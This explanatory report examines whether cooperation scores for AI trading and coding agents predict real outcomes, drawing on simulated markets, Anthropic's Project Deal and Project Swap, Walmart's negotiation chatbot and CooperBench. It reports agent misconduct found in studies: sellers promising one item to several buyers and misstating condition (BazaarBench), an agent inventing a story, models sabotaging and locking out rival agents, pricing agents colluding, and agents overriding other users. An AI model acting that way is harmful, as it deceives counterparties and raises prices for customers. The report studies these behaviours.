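Suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and the seller's cost is $40. If neither knows the other's limit, the buyer might bid $75 and the seller might ask $55, and they trade at $65 for a joint surplus of $50. If both know the exact figures, the seller may ask $80 because the buyer could afford it, and the buyer may bid $50 because the seller could accept it. They don't trade, and the $50 is lost. This happened with Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The pairs the auction formed could have produced over 99% of the available gains, but the buyers' bids were below the sellers' asks.

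The drop from 94.6% to 64.1% for Opus 5.5 applies only to these auctions. In a second setting, two agents bartered quantities of two goods. Exact information raised Sonnet 5's realised gains from 72.1% to 85.6% but lowered those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8%. With ten goods, exact information helped nine of the ten models, presumably because good swaps were harder to find. More information helps agents find valuable trades but also helps them compete over the gains, and which effect is larger depends on the market.

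A cooperation test that measures how hard an agent pushes when it knows the other side's limit could plausibly predict losses in an open-book auction, but there would be much less to predict when agents see only rankings. Erdogan and colleagues did not compare their markets with real ones, and call for studies with real-world data and deployed agents. Their margins of error cover differences between markets but not between repeated runs of the same model.

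### The model on the other side

Four of the models also traded with one another. Full information had helped Gemini 3.7 Flash in auctions against copies of itself, but it hurt every pairing of Gemini with a different model. The result from identical agents was therefore a poor guide to markets with different agents, such as real ones.

Two studies compare AI agents in simulated markets with people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices and trades in double auctions settled at the competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand, less reliably with AI traders than with human ones. Behavior also differed considerably between models and between buyers and sellers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets for expert services with an earlier laboratory experiment on people that used the same setup. About 50%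 to 60% of the human sellers took part. Participation among the AI agents was generally higher, often close to 100%, but customers in the simulated markets concentrated on fewer sellers.

These comparisons with people show that simulated agents can follow the rules of a human market without reproducing its results. They are valuable, although a laboratory market is still an experiment.

### When the simulation creates the effect

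A detail of the software can also produce an apparent market outcome. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) audited their own simulation of hotel bookings, in which they had tested two platform rules. One rule blocked sellers from asking about a buyer's budget, and the other stopped them from forcing extras such as breakfast into the basic price. Across three sizes of the same model, the rules appeared to raise welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units.

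But sellers under the rules had also used a different offer format. They priced extras separately, and the software picked the best combination for the buyer, while sellers without the rules had to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of one bundle. When Zhu and Chang gave all sellers the same format, the effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. They then reran the cases of the four buyers the rules had seemed to help most, three more times each. The average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval that included zero.

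The sellers may also not have been seeking profit in the way the researchers assumed. When Zhu and Chang put extra pressure on a seller to make money, its average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. That test covered only three buyers, so it can't show that pressure generally lowers profit, but it gives a reason to check whether an agent told to be self-interested behaves that way. A researcher who used the original hotel results as a criterion might have predicted the effect of an offer format.

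### BazaarBench: checking claims against records

Magentic Marketplace can detect an order that fails to meet a customer's needs, but it doesn't follow agents after they make a purchase. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) simulates a second-hand market in which 100 agents buy from and sell to one another over weeks. It records each item's owner, its condition and which buyers have a claim on it, so researchers can catch a seller who promises the same phone to two people.

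They first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with a different model behind all 100 agents. They then copied each market, put a model under test in control of the same 20 agents, and ran it for another week. This suits a study of prediction better than a market of identical agents, because every tested model faces the same neighbours with the same histories. Weidmann and Deming separated a person's contribution from that of their teammates in a similar way, except that the neighbours here don't change at random.

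Five models took this test under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure, and adversarial instructions to exploit other traders. The table gives the share of the tested sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
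| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

The figures in the first column, for sellers told to be honest, are closer together. Deadlines increased attempts to promise one item to several buyers from 71 to 107, even though sellers were not told to cheat.

The usual business measures would have missed most of this. The platform counted 86% of deals as complete under ordinary instructions and 83% under adversarial ones. Average weekly earnings per tested agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from sales of items the sellers had never held. By either measure, dishonest agents would appear to do as well as honest ones or better, so a cooperation score that correctly identified the honest agents could appear to have no predictive value or to predict worse results.

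The earnings gain depends on a design choice, however. Buyers could inspect an item before confirming a purchase in person, but the inspection tool returned the quality stored with the listing, not the quality of the seller's actual item. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that inspection reveals the problem and the buyer refuses. Earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under adversarial ones, so nearly all of the gain from cheating disappeared. Real buyers probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

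The items and starting prices come from a public sample of eBay listings, but the traders and their histories are invented. Wang and colleagues did not compare the agents' behaviour with that of eBay's users, and they warn that the results are not estimates of fraud on a live platform.

### Diagon: bidding, wealth and selection

In Liu, Shang and Jin's *Diagon* (2026), agents trade work instead of goods. The market has 25 agents, built from five models with five sets of skills. Each agent receives real tasks from existing benchmarks, such as data queries and document editing, that it can't do itself. It must put them out to tender, and other agents submit sealed bids. The winner does the work. The buyer must pay at least half of the agreed price and decides whether to pay the rest after seeing the result. Every six rounds, the software removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

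Each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, net of computing cost, as when agents did their own tasks. But buyers were poor judges of middling work, and they underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Agents that paid a larger share of what they had agreed to pay tended to end up richer (correlation 0.44), even though paying in full costs money.

That correlation comes from payments and balances in the same simulated runs, so it is limited evidence that cooperative behaviour predicts wealth. Wealth in Diagon also depends directly on general capability, because an agent that completes benchmark tasks cheaply keeps the money it saves.

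Changes to the rules had large effects here too. When agents could see which model they were dealing with, they traded much less with agents built on other models, and neither quality nor wealth improved as expected. Replacing three agents every three rounds lowered both quality and wealth. The population changes as poor agents disappear, so an agent's wealth also depends on when the researchers end the simulation. Liu and colleagues have not tested Diagon against a working marketplace, and they call field evaluation with platform operators and users an important next step.

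### Validating a simulated market

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to make the missing comparison between simulated and real markets. Researchers would take systems already ranked on a real-world leaderboard, rank them by a market outcome in a simulation, and correlate the two rankings. A high correlation would suggest that the simulation captures something about real competition.

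The choice of leaderboard would be crucial for a cooperation benchmark, because a simulation could perfectly match one that mainly reflects capability without measuring cooperation. The comparison would need records of how the same systems fared in actual trade, and enough systems for a meaningful correlation. Companies that run commercial systems keep such records but rarely publish them. The most accessible evidence comes from small experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded people's real belongings.

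## Project Deal and Project Swap: agents trading people's belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports the results of a week in December 2025 when AI agents bought and sold the unwanted belongings of 69 people who work in the company's San Francisco office. Unlike the customers in simulated markets, these participants owned the goods, set their own prices and handed the items over afterwards.

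### From interview to handover

Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The researchers turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave the agent $100 to spend. After the experiment, each participant received a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent, so participants received more money if their agents negotiated better prices.

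The market ran on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary language. The agents did not check with their owners before agreeing to anything, and nobody could step in once trading had begun. (Anthropic adds that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.)

One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent said it was looking for a bike, and an agent for Rowan's colleague Celine offered an old folding bike that needed some repairs for around $75. Rowan's agent mentioned the tyres and the latch and bid $55. Celine's agent suggested $65, and they agreed.

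The researchers ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals in Run A would count. Participants could watch Runs A and B, but they learned which run was real and how the runs differed only after completing a survey about the results of all four.

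Run A produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, from more than 500 listed items. People then brought in the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls that an agent had bought as a present for itself, with its owner's permission.

### What the stronger model gained

Because the researchers assigned models at random in Runs B and C, they could compare how the same employee, with the same things to sell and the same instructions, did with Opus in one run and with Haiku in the other. This removes the effect of differences between people, such as who had the more desirable belongings.

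| Outcome | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price received as the seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as the buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

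The last two rows come from a single regression on all 782 completed deals in the four runs. It gives each item its own baseline price, allows for differences between runs, and adds an amount for the model on each side:

price = item baseline + run effect + 2.68 × (seller uses Opus) − 2.45 × (buyer uses Opus)

By this estimate, if one Haiku agent would sell an item to another for $20, an Opus agent would sell it to a Haiku agent for $22.68 and buy it from one for $17.55. Two Opus agents would settle at $20.23, so the advantage nearly disappears when both sides have the stronger model. The price effects measure value claimed, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. For example, Rowan paid $65 for Celine's bike when Opus represented her and $38 when Haiku did, so Celine's $27 gain was Rowan's loss.

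The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so a difference of about $2.50 is a noticeable fraction of a typical price. Each run averaged about 196 deals, or 2.8 sales and 2.8 purchases per person, so the two price effects together would be worth a less impressive total of about $14.50 to each participant.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice what the regression attributes to the buyer's model. The two averages cover different items, so the Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things.

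Even the regression has a weakness, because the researchers randomised the models but not the deals. An Opus agent might get a higher price for a bike because it haggles better, or because it finds the colleague who wants the bike most. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus agents found better opportunities, the estimate could overstate the model's effect on prices. The owner would be happy either way, but a researcher deciding which skill a test should measure would need to separate the two explanations.

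The extra two deals per person look more like a gain for everyone, because a missed deal creates no joint surplus. But Opus agents may have made some of them at the expense of colleagues with Haiku, perhaps by reaching a popular item first, because the mixed markets may have had as many deals overall as the real one. Run A, the real market, had 186 deals, and the other three runs had 596 between them, or about 199 each. Unless Run D, the other all-Opus market, had more than 224 deals, the mixed markets averaged at least as many as Run A.

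The interviews recorded sellers' minimum prices and what buyers would pay, so a researcher could estimate the joint surplus of many of these deals directly. The published comparisons instead use prices, numbers of deals and people's opinions.

### Two criteria that disagree

Price and user satisfaction are both sensible criteria for judging an agent that trades on someone's behalf. In Project Deal, the choice of model clearly affected price but had no detectable effect on satisfaction. People rated their satisfaction with deals made by Opus 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale than with deals made by Haiku, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.378). The survey also asked them to rank the four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run.

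Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* went further, reporting that the losers had no idea they were losing. The survey makes the finding more surprising because participants saw the results of all four runs together. The owner of a lab-grown ruby that Opus sold for $65 and Haiku for $35 could compare both prices, whereas in an ordinary market the owner would see only one.

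However, the survey was too small to establish that people didn't notice. If the true rate of preference for Opus is 17 in 28, a study would need around 170 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 95% interval for the difference in satisfaction ratings runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7 points, so Opus could have made people moderately happier. Some of the disagreement between the two criteria may arise because the price estimates, which draw on 782 deals, are more precise than the rankings, which draw on 28 people.

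The fairness ratings are harder to interpret. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. But a deal rated 2 and a deal rated 6 average to 4, the rating for a perfectly fair deal. If the two ends represented the seller and the buyer, Opus agents that sold high and bought low would have pushed the ratings in opposite directions, and the average would have hidden both effects. The average distance from 4 would better measure how unfair the deals seemed.

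Price and satisfaction may also differ for good reason, even in a large survey. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. At a reasonable price this would count as a successful deal, although he probably wouldn't have bought it himself. Another participant's agent arranged for a colleague to spend a day with the participant's dog for free, and the visit took place. This deal adds nothing to the value of the market, but it may have pleased both people more than selling a lamp would have.

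The choice between these criteria affects what a cooperation score can predict. An agent that shares information and looks for trades that suit both sides might find its owner a better match but pay $2 too much. If this happened across many agents, cooperation scores could correlate positively with owners' satisfaction and negatively with how favorable their prices were. A researcher who measured only one of these outcomes would miss the other correlation.

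### Aggressive instructions

Some participants asked for a gentle agent. Mark, for example, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Another participant, Brian, told his agent to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Claude read all the interviews and judged whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining, and the researchers compared the results.

Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold (5.2 percentage points, p = 0.43). Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once the researchers accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not significant. Buyers with aggressive agents paid $0.56 more, which is also indistinguishable from zero. (The $1 figure is hard to interpret, because the footnote describes its outcome as a fraction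 of the gap between the asking price and the minimum.)

This result is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because the researchers assigned the models at random but participants chose their own instructions. Participants who wanted aggressive agents also asked for higher prices, and they may have differed in what they were selling or how much they cared about selling it. A yes-or-no label treats a mild request to be firm the same as an order to start with low offers.

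Vaccaro and colleagues kept the model fixed in their competition and found that dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal. Anthropic also notes some tension between its findings and research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform. The results may differ because the competition's entrants wrote instructions to win, some with detailed methods of preparation, whereas Project Deal's participants mostly described a manner of speaking, which an agent can adopt without bargaining any differently. Rowan's agent, for example, spoke as a cowboy throughout and settled for $65, the midpoint between $55 and $75.

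### What Project Deal could validate

A cooperation score cannot explain why some agents did better than others in Project Deal's Run A, because all 69 participants' agents used Opus 4.5 and so have the same score. Run A alone therefore cannot test whether the score has incremental validity, even though it has the best outcome data, since people received real goods and money.

Strictly speaking, Run A contained 69 systems, since each agent had its own instructions. A researcher could test cooperation under each set of instructions, as in a contest between prompts, and see whether the scores predict the outcomes. But the instructions also determined what each agent had to sell and how much it could accept. An agent selling a good bike will earn more than one selling an old plush toy, whatever its social skill. To remove this difference, the researcher would have to give every agent the same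 goods, and the agents would no longer be trading the participants' own belongings.

Runs B and C do vary the model, but they include only two. With two models, any score on which they differ has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 with any outcome on which they differ. Opus 4.5 did better on price than Haiku 4.5, so a mathematics test on which Opus scores higher would predict the price results perfectly, as would a cooperation test on which Opus scores higher or the cost of running each model. The two tests would also have a correlation of 1 with each other, so the denominator of the incremental validity formula, 1 − r_gc², would be zero and the gain from adding the second test would be undefined. More trades between the same two models would not change that.

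Nobody carried out the deals in Runs B and C either. Participants had a reason to take all four runs seriously, because they ranked the results without knowing which run was real, but the purchases in Runs B and C existed only on a list. An agent that exaggerates an item's condition can look good on price until the buyer sees the item, and only Run A reached that point. One agent in the exchange about the dog made up a story about moving into a new home. That was harmless, but a false claim about a bike's brakes would matter at the handover. The experiment can't show whether Haiku's agents would have caused more such problems than Opus's.

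Adding models helps only if their cooperation doesn't simply track their general capability, and the evidence on this is mixed. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model had to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, and didn't know about one another at first. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals. Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. By that measure, the more capable model was also more cooperative. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated. Whether a cooperation score adds anything to a capability score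 could therefore depend on whether it measures how often agents reach a truce or how often they lock each other out.

### Project Swap

In September 2026, Anthropic published Project Swap, a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent onto a trading floor to pitch books and negotiate trades with other people's agents. The goal was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

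Participants also ranked ten books according to their interests. To score how well each agent represented its owner, the researchers checked whether the two preferred the same book in each pair. The agents matched their owners on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45 for an average agent, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

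This accuracy is also low enough to cause many bad trades. Suppose an agent holds one book, another agent offers a different one, and the first accepts whenever it believes its owner would prefer the offered book. If it is right about 61% of such pairs, 39 of every 100 swaps it accepts will leave its owner with a book they like less, however well it negotiated. The real share of bad swaps could be lower, because agents may trade mostly when the choice is obvious, such as when a reader has said they can't stand horror.

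This agrees with the project's main finding about the market. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners. A test of bargaining skill would predict those losses poorly, since even an agent correctly identified as the best negotiator could have bargained hard for a book its owner did not want.

If every model has the same short conversation to go on, the missing information might lower all their results without changing their ranking. But it also makes outcomes noisier and harder to predict from any score, because whether a clever trade helps the owner depends partly on whether the agent guessed the owner's taste correctly. Longer interviews would reduce the noise. They might also have a drawback in markets with money, since Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment showed that an agent with a description of its owner can reveal a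 lot about what that person would pay.

A test of how well an agent cooperates with the person it represents might do better. In a five-minute interview, a system that asks the right questions would serve that person better than one that makes small talk. A benchmark could have several systems interview the same people, then compare each system's guesses about their preferences with the people's own rankings. Some of the differences between systems would still come from general capability, since a model that has read more about books will probably guess better.

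### Re-running the markets with other models

Project Swap improves on Project Deal because, after the trading, the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Both projects found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Because the researchers set the instructions in the re-runs, Project Swap's finding doesn't depend on what kind of person asks for an aggressive agent.

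How much more the model matters than its instructions depends on which models and instructions the researchers compared. Switching the instructions from "be friendly" to "be firm" may be a small change compared with replacing a small model with a frontier model. Anthropic's result may therefore not hold for a company that spends months refining its instructions.

If the result does hold widely, a model's cooperation score would remain useful when different owners gave their agents different instructions, and testers wouldn't have to repeat the test for every customer. But general capability also depends mostly on the model, so the result would make it more likely that a general capability score already predicts the outcome.

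The book rankings are in one way a better criterion than Project Deal's prices, because they come from the participants rather than from the agents or a model that grades the agents, and they stay the same whichever model does the trading. In Project Deal, the price limits came from Claude's interviews, so a misunderstanding in an interview could have affected both the agent's behaviour and the standard used to judge it. The rankings are also imperfect, since a person may rank a book highly and then not finish it.

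Dozens of repeats also reduce how much luck in any one market affects the results, though they don't add models to the comparison. The repeats start from real people's tastes, but they are still simulations, because nobody receives a book from them.

Anthropic describes Project Swap as a miniature market of Claudes, and Project Deal's agents were all Claudes too. Agents running the same model can behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents together on a programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Two agents that think alike may find a deal more easily, or may each wait for the other to make the first offer. A market with agents from several companies could rank the Claude models differently.

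### The score that neither project took

Neither project tested its models for cooperation before trading began. Their results can show that the choice of model matters, but not that a cooperation test would have identified the right model, or done so better than a general capability index.

Suitable tests are starting to appear. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in four environments where several simulated users share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. The problems varied considerably by model and environment, with some agents stalling as the team grew, overriding other users' requests or making unsupported claims about other people. Three of the environments are available as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

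In the benchmark, as in Project Swap, each agent acts for one person and has to deal with other people's agents. But the benchmark's tasks are about sharing, while a seller in a market is also a rival. An agent that lets others have their fair share of a food budget might also accept too low a price when selling its owner's belongings, such as $35 for a ruby.

As with PieArena's planning software, the rules an agent works under can change its score. Paliskara and colleagues found that requiring agents to read their messages before placing a group order rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task. A model that often ignores its messages would score poorly without this rule, but it could do well in a market where the software makes every agent read an offer before replying.

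## Deployed agents: supplier negotiations, pricing algorithms and coding teams

Companies have used software to negotiate contracts and set prices for years, and more recently they have used teams of AI agents to work on code. To validate a cooperation score against this work, a researcher would need records from many systems that had also taken the cooperation test, and an outcome that clearly counts as success.

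### Walmart's automated supplier negotiations

Walmart has more suppliers than its staff can negotiate with individually, so it gave some of these negotiations to a chatbot from the company Pactum. Van Hoek and colleagues described the pilot in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. According to ASCM, an association for supply chain professionals, Walmart had hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the suppliers and reached it with 64%, in 11 days on average and with savings of 1.5%. It later extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, where the chatbot closed deals with 68% of participating suppliers and saved an average of 3%.

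According to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, Walmart gives the chatbot its budget and needs, and the chatbot discusses prices, discounts and payment terms with the vendors' human representatives. Walmart sets precise limits on what the chatbot may concede. Looser limits would probably let it close more deals without negotiating any better, so the closing rate partly measures how much Walmart is willing to concede.

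The rate also depends on which suppliers are counted. Pactum's sales page *Capture savings* reports that 63% of contacted suppliers start a negotiation. If 68% of those reached a deal, the chatbot would have closed with about 43% of the suppliers it contacted. The two figures may come from different campaigns, but a researcher comparing systems would need to know whether each rate includes suppliers who never replied.

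Savings are an incomplete measure of the value Walmart claims. Suppose a supplier with a $100,000 contract offers a 1% discount in return for payment 60 days earlier. If the supplier borrows at 12% a year, early payment saves it about $2,000, for a net gain of about $1,000 after the discount. If Walmart's cost of money is 3% a year, paying early costs it about $500, for a net gain of about $500. The deal creates a joint surplus of about $1,500, but the savings figure would show $1,000 for Walmart and nothing for the supplier.

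Suppliers' opinions might reveal some of the missing value. PYMNTS reports that 83% found the chatbot easy to use and about three quarters preferred it to a human negotiator. ASCM suggests one reason is that suppliers could consider an offer at their own pace. But a teaching case from Thunderbird, a business school, describes difficulty maintaining supplier relationships at Walmart and the shipping company Maersk. Suppliers can find the chatbot convenient but still want a person to call when a delivery goes wrong.

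The published results describe only one system, which is the main problem with using them to validate a cooperation score. Walmart's 20% goal can't replace results from a second system, because it reflects Walmart's expectations rather than what another negotiator would have achieved with the same suppliers.

A firm could make the comparison by randomly assigning suppliers to different systems. Pactum suggests a pilot of around 150 negotiations. A system that reached a deal in 68% of them would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 76%, which is precise enough to identify a very poor system but not to rank several good ones. Pactum advertises that it stores every offer, counteroffer and decision, so the necessary records exist, but they belong to Pactum and its customers.

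Later deployments are harder to interpret. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) divides them into three stages. In the assisted stage, software drafts and advises. In the semi-autonomous stage, it negotiates within limits but people make the critical decisions. In the fully autonomous stage, it negotiates from start to finish, as Walmart's does for frequently purchased, low-margin goods. At Maersk, the software got better prices after more rounds with a particular supplier, and a human expert approved the final agreement. A good result at Maersk could therefore be due to the software, its history with that supplier or the expert's screening of bad deals.

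### Deals between agents and their reputations

When both sides use agents, the result also depends on which agent the other side uses. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* ran 9,840 simulated supply negotiations with nine models from three companies. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, the buyer took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. When the best models from different companies negotiated, swapping their roles as buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. More capable models created more joint surplus, but capability did not reliably determine who got it.

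The instructions affected the split even more. The researchers told each agent how costly delay was, and these patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. A record of a real deal would therefore need to include both agents' models and instructions before anyone could attribute the result to one model's skill.

Companies have begun to build the infrastructure for such deals. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, lists protocols (shared technical rules) that let agents use tools, make payments and identify themselves. None of them determines who gets a scarce item when several agents want it. Aldridge also describes a 1993 experiment in which simulated traders that bid at random, but were barred from making a loss, captured nearly as much of the available gains as human traders did. In a market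 with rules that good, total gains would barely differ between a cooperative agent and a careless one, so they would make a poor criterion.

An agent's reputation is a more direct record of its conduct. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for recording reputations on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Agents sign up in an identity registry, others leave feedback on them in a reputation registry, and agents can request independent checks of their work through a validation registry. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026.

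In principle this is very close to the criterion a cooperation benchmark needs. Counterparts rate the agents over many dealings, and anybody can download the ratings. A researcher could run the benchmark on several hundred registered agents and see whether their scores predict the feedback they later receive.

In practice, the feedback may not describe any dealings. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, summarises measurements from three blockchains. More than 98% of feedback records included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Removing the feedback of suspect reviewers left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Chain and 86.8% on Base with no feedback.

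Raising an agent's reputation is also cheap. Suppose a customer only deals with agents rated above 90 out of 100, and an agent's single review gave it 82. One perfect rating from an invented customer lifts its average to 91. On each of the three blockchains, one perfect rating was enough to take the median rated agent above 90. Submitting it cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain. A cooperation score that correlated with these ratings might reflect which owners are willing to buy reviews.

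*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) attributes the weakness to the standard's design. The standard records identities and feedback but relies on other systems to supply evidence, combine the ratings and keep out fake reviewers, and those systems have not appeared yet. Counting only feedback with proof of payment would make the record more trustworthy but might leave under 2% of it. Owners may also replace the model behind an agent without giving the agent a new identity, in which case its old ratings would describe a different system from the one a researcher had tested.

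### Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

Two systems can also cooperate at the expense of people outside the deal. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this among petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

German stations have to report their price changes to a public authority, so the researchers could follow prices in great detail. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if it shifted sharply in more than one of these ways at about the same time.

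A station might buy software because its owner expects a profitable year, which would make the software look more effective than it is. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, because a head office's decision is less likely to depend on local conditions.

Margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) rose only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose if both did. In the 2020 working paper, that rise was 28% and began about a year after both had adopted.

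These comparisons make it harder to attribute the results to better pricing alone. Software that predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no rivals, and stations whose only rival had not adopted it. The year's delay fits another explanation, that the programs gradually learned that cutting prices only provoked an immediate response. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers observed prices and not the programs.

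If a station's margin was 10 cents a litre, raising it by 28% would add €1.40 to the price of 50 litres. Most drivers would still buy about as much petrol, so the stations' gain would be almost entirely their customers' loss. A test would therefore record successful cooperation if it counted only the two sellers' profits, but almost no joint gain if it also counted the drivers' losses.

Language models can do the same thing much faster. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market where each had the same wholesale cost of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such a market, sellers undercut one another until the price falls close to 10. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public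 listings.

A cooperation score might therefore predict higher profits for sellers and, equally well, higher prices for customers, which harm them. A regulator could use such a score as a warning. A researcher would have to choose the criterion, and whose gains it counts, before looking at the correlation, because otherwise either result could be counted as a success.

The petrol data have an advantage over Walmart's because the outcome is public and covers thousands of competing businesses. But nobody outside the industry can tell which program set which price, so researchers can't give those programs a cooperation test and compare the results with the outcome.

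### Pairs of coding agents and the solo baseline

The output of a team of coding agents is easier to judge than the fairness of a price, because software can be run and tested. Giving the same work to a single agent also shows how much of the team's performance comes from ordinary programming skill.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 popular open-source software libraries. Each task involves two features that are compatible but whose code overlaps. In the paired version, two agents each build one feature in separate copies of the code and can message each other. Software then merges their work and runs the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent builds both.

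In one task, two agents had to add different options to a function that sorts items into groups. One option ignored capitalization and the other reversed the order. They exchanged ten messages, totalling over 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. They never confirmed whether the function should ignore capitalization by default, and their versions were inconsistent.

The table converts the number of tasks that each model completed into a share of all 652.

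| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each | Pairs' successes relative to solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 73% |

Every model did worse in pairs than alone. Khatua and colleagues conclude that coding ability does not predict coordination ability, since MiniMax-M2 kept the smallest share of its solo performance and the weakest programmer, Qwen3-30B, kept the largest. But that share is a misleading measure for a model that can hardly do the tasks alone. Qwen3-30B's loss of 11 tasks was small because it had solved only 41 alone.

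The solo and paired results correlate at about 0.95, so solo performance accounts for roughly 90% of the variance in the models' paired results. With five models, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.40 to nearly 1. Still, the ranking of paired results mostly reflects programming ability. The clearest exception is MiniMax-M2, whose pairs completed 91 tasks, about 35 fewer than a straight line through the five results predicts. A cooperation score could improve the prediction by accounting for differences like this.

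Solo performance is a natural control because the tasks, tests, model and basic software stay the same, but a general capability index includes mathematics and other skills that may have little to do with adding features to a library. Weidmann and Deming similarly measured what people could do alone on each kind of problem before crediting them with teamwork. Entering the solo score into a regression, as they did, is better than subtracting it or dividing by it, because either calculation can make a weak system look better than it is.

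The control is imperfect because one agent has to keep track of both features, while each member of a pair builds only one and has its own allowance of 100 actions. On a longer job, a single agent could lose track of its work and do worse than a team. Solo performance is therefore a predictor of team performance, not an upper limit on it.

The gap between solo and paired work also depends on how the software organises the pair. *Relic* (2026) compared three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent working alone completed 26, two agents in the benchmark's standard arrangement completed 13, and two agents under the study's own system for organising teams completed 28. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to mean much, but under the study's system the pair no longer did worse than a single agent, even though the model was the same.

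### Anthropic's coordination experiments

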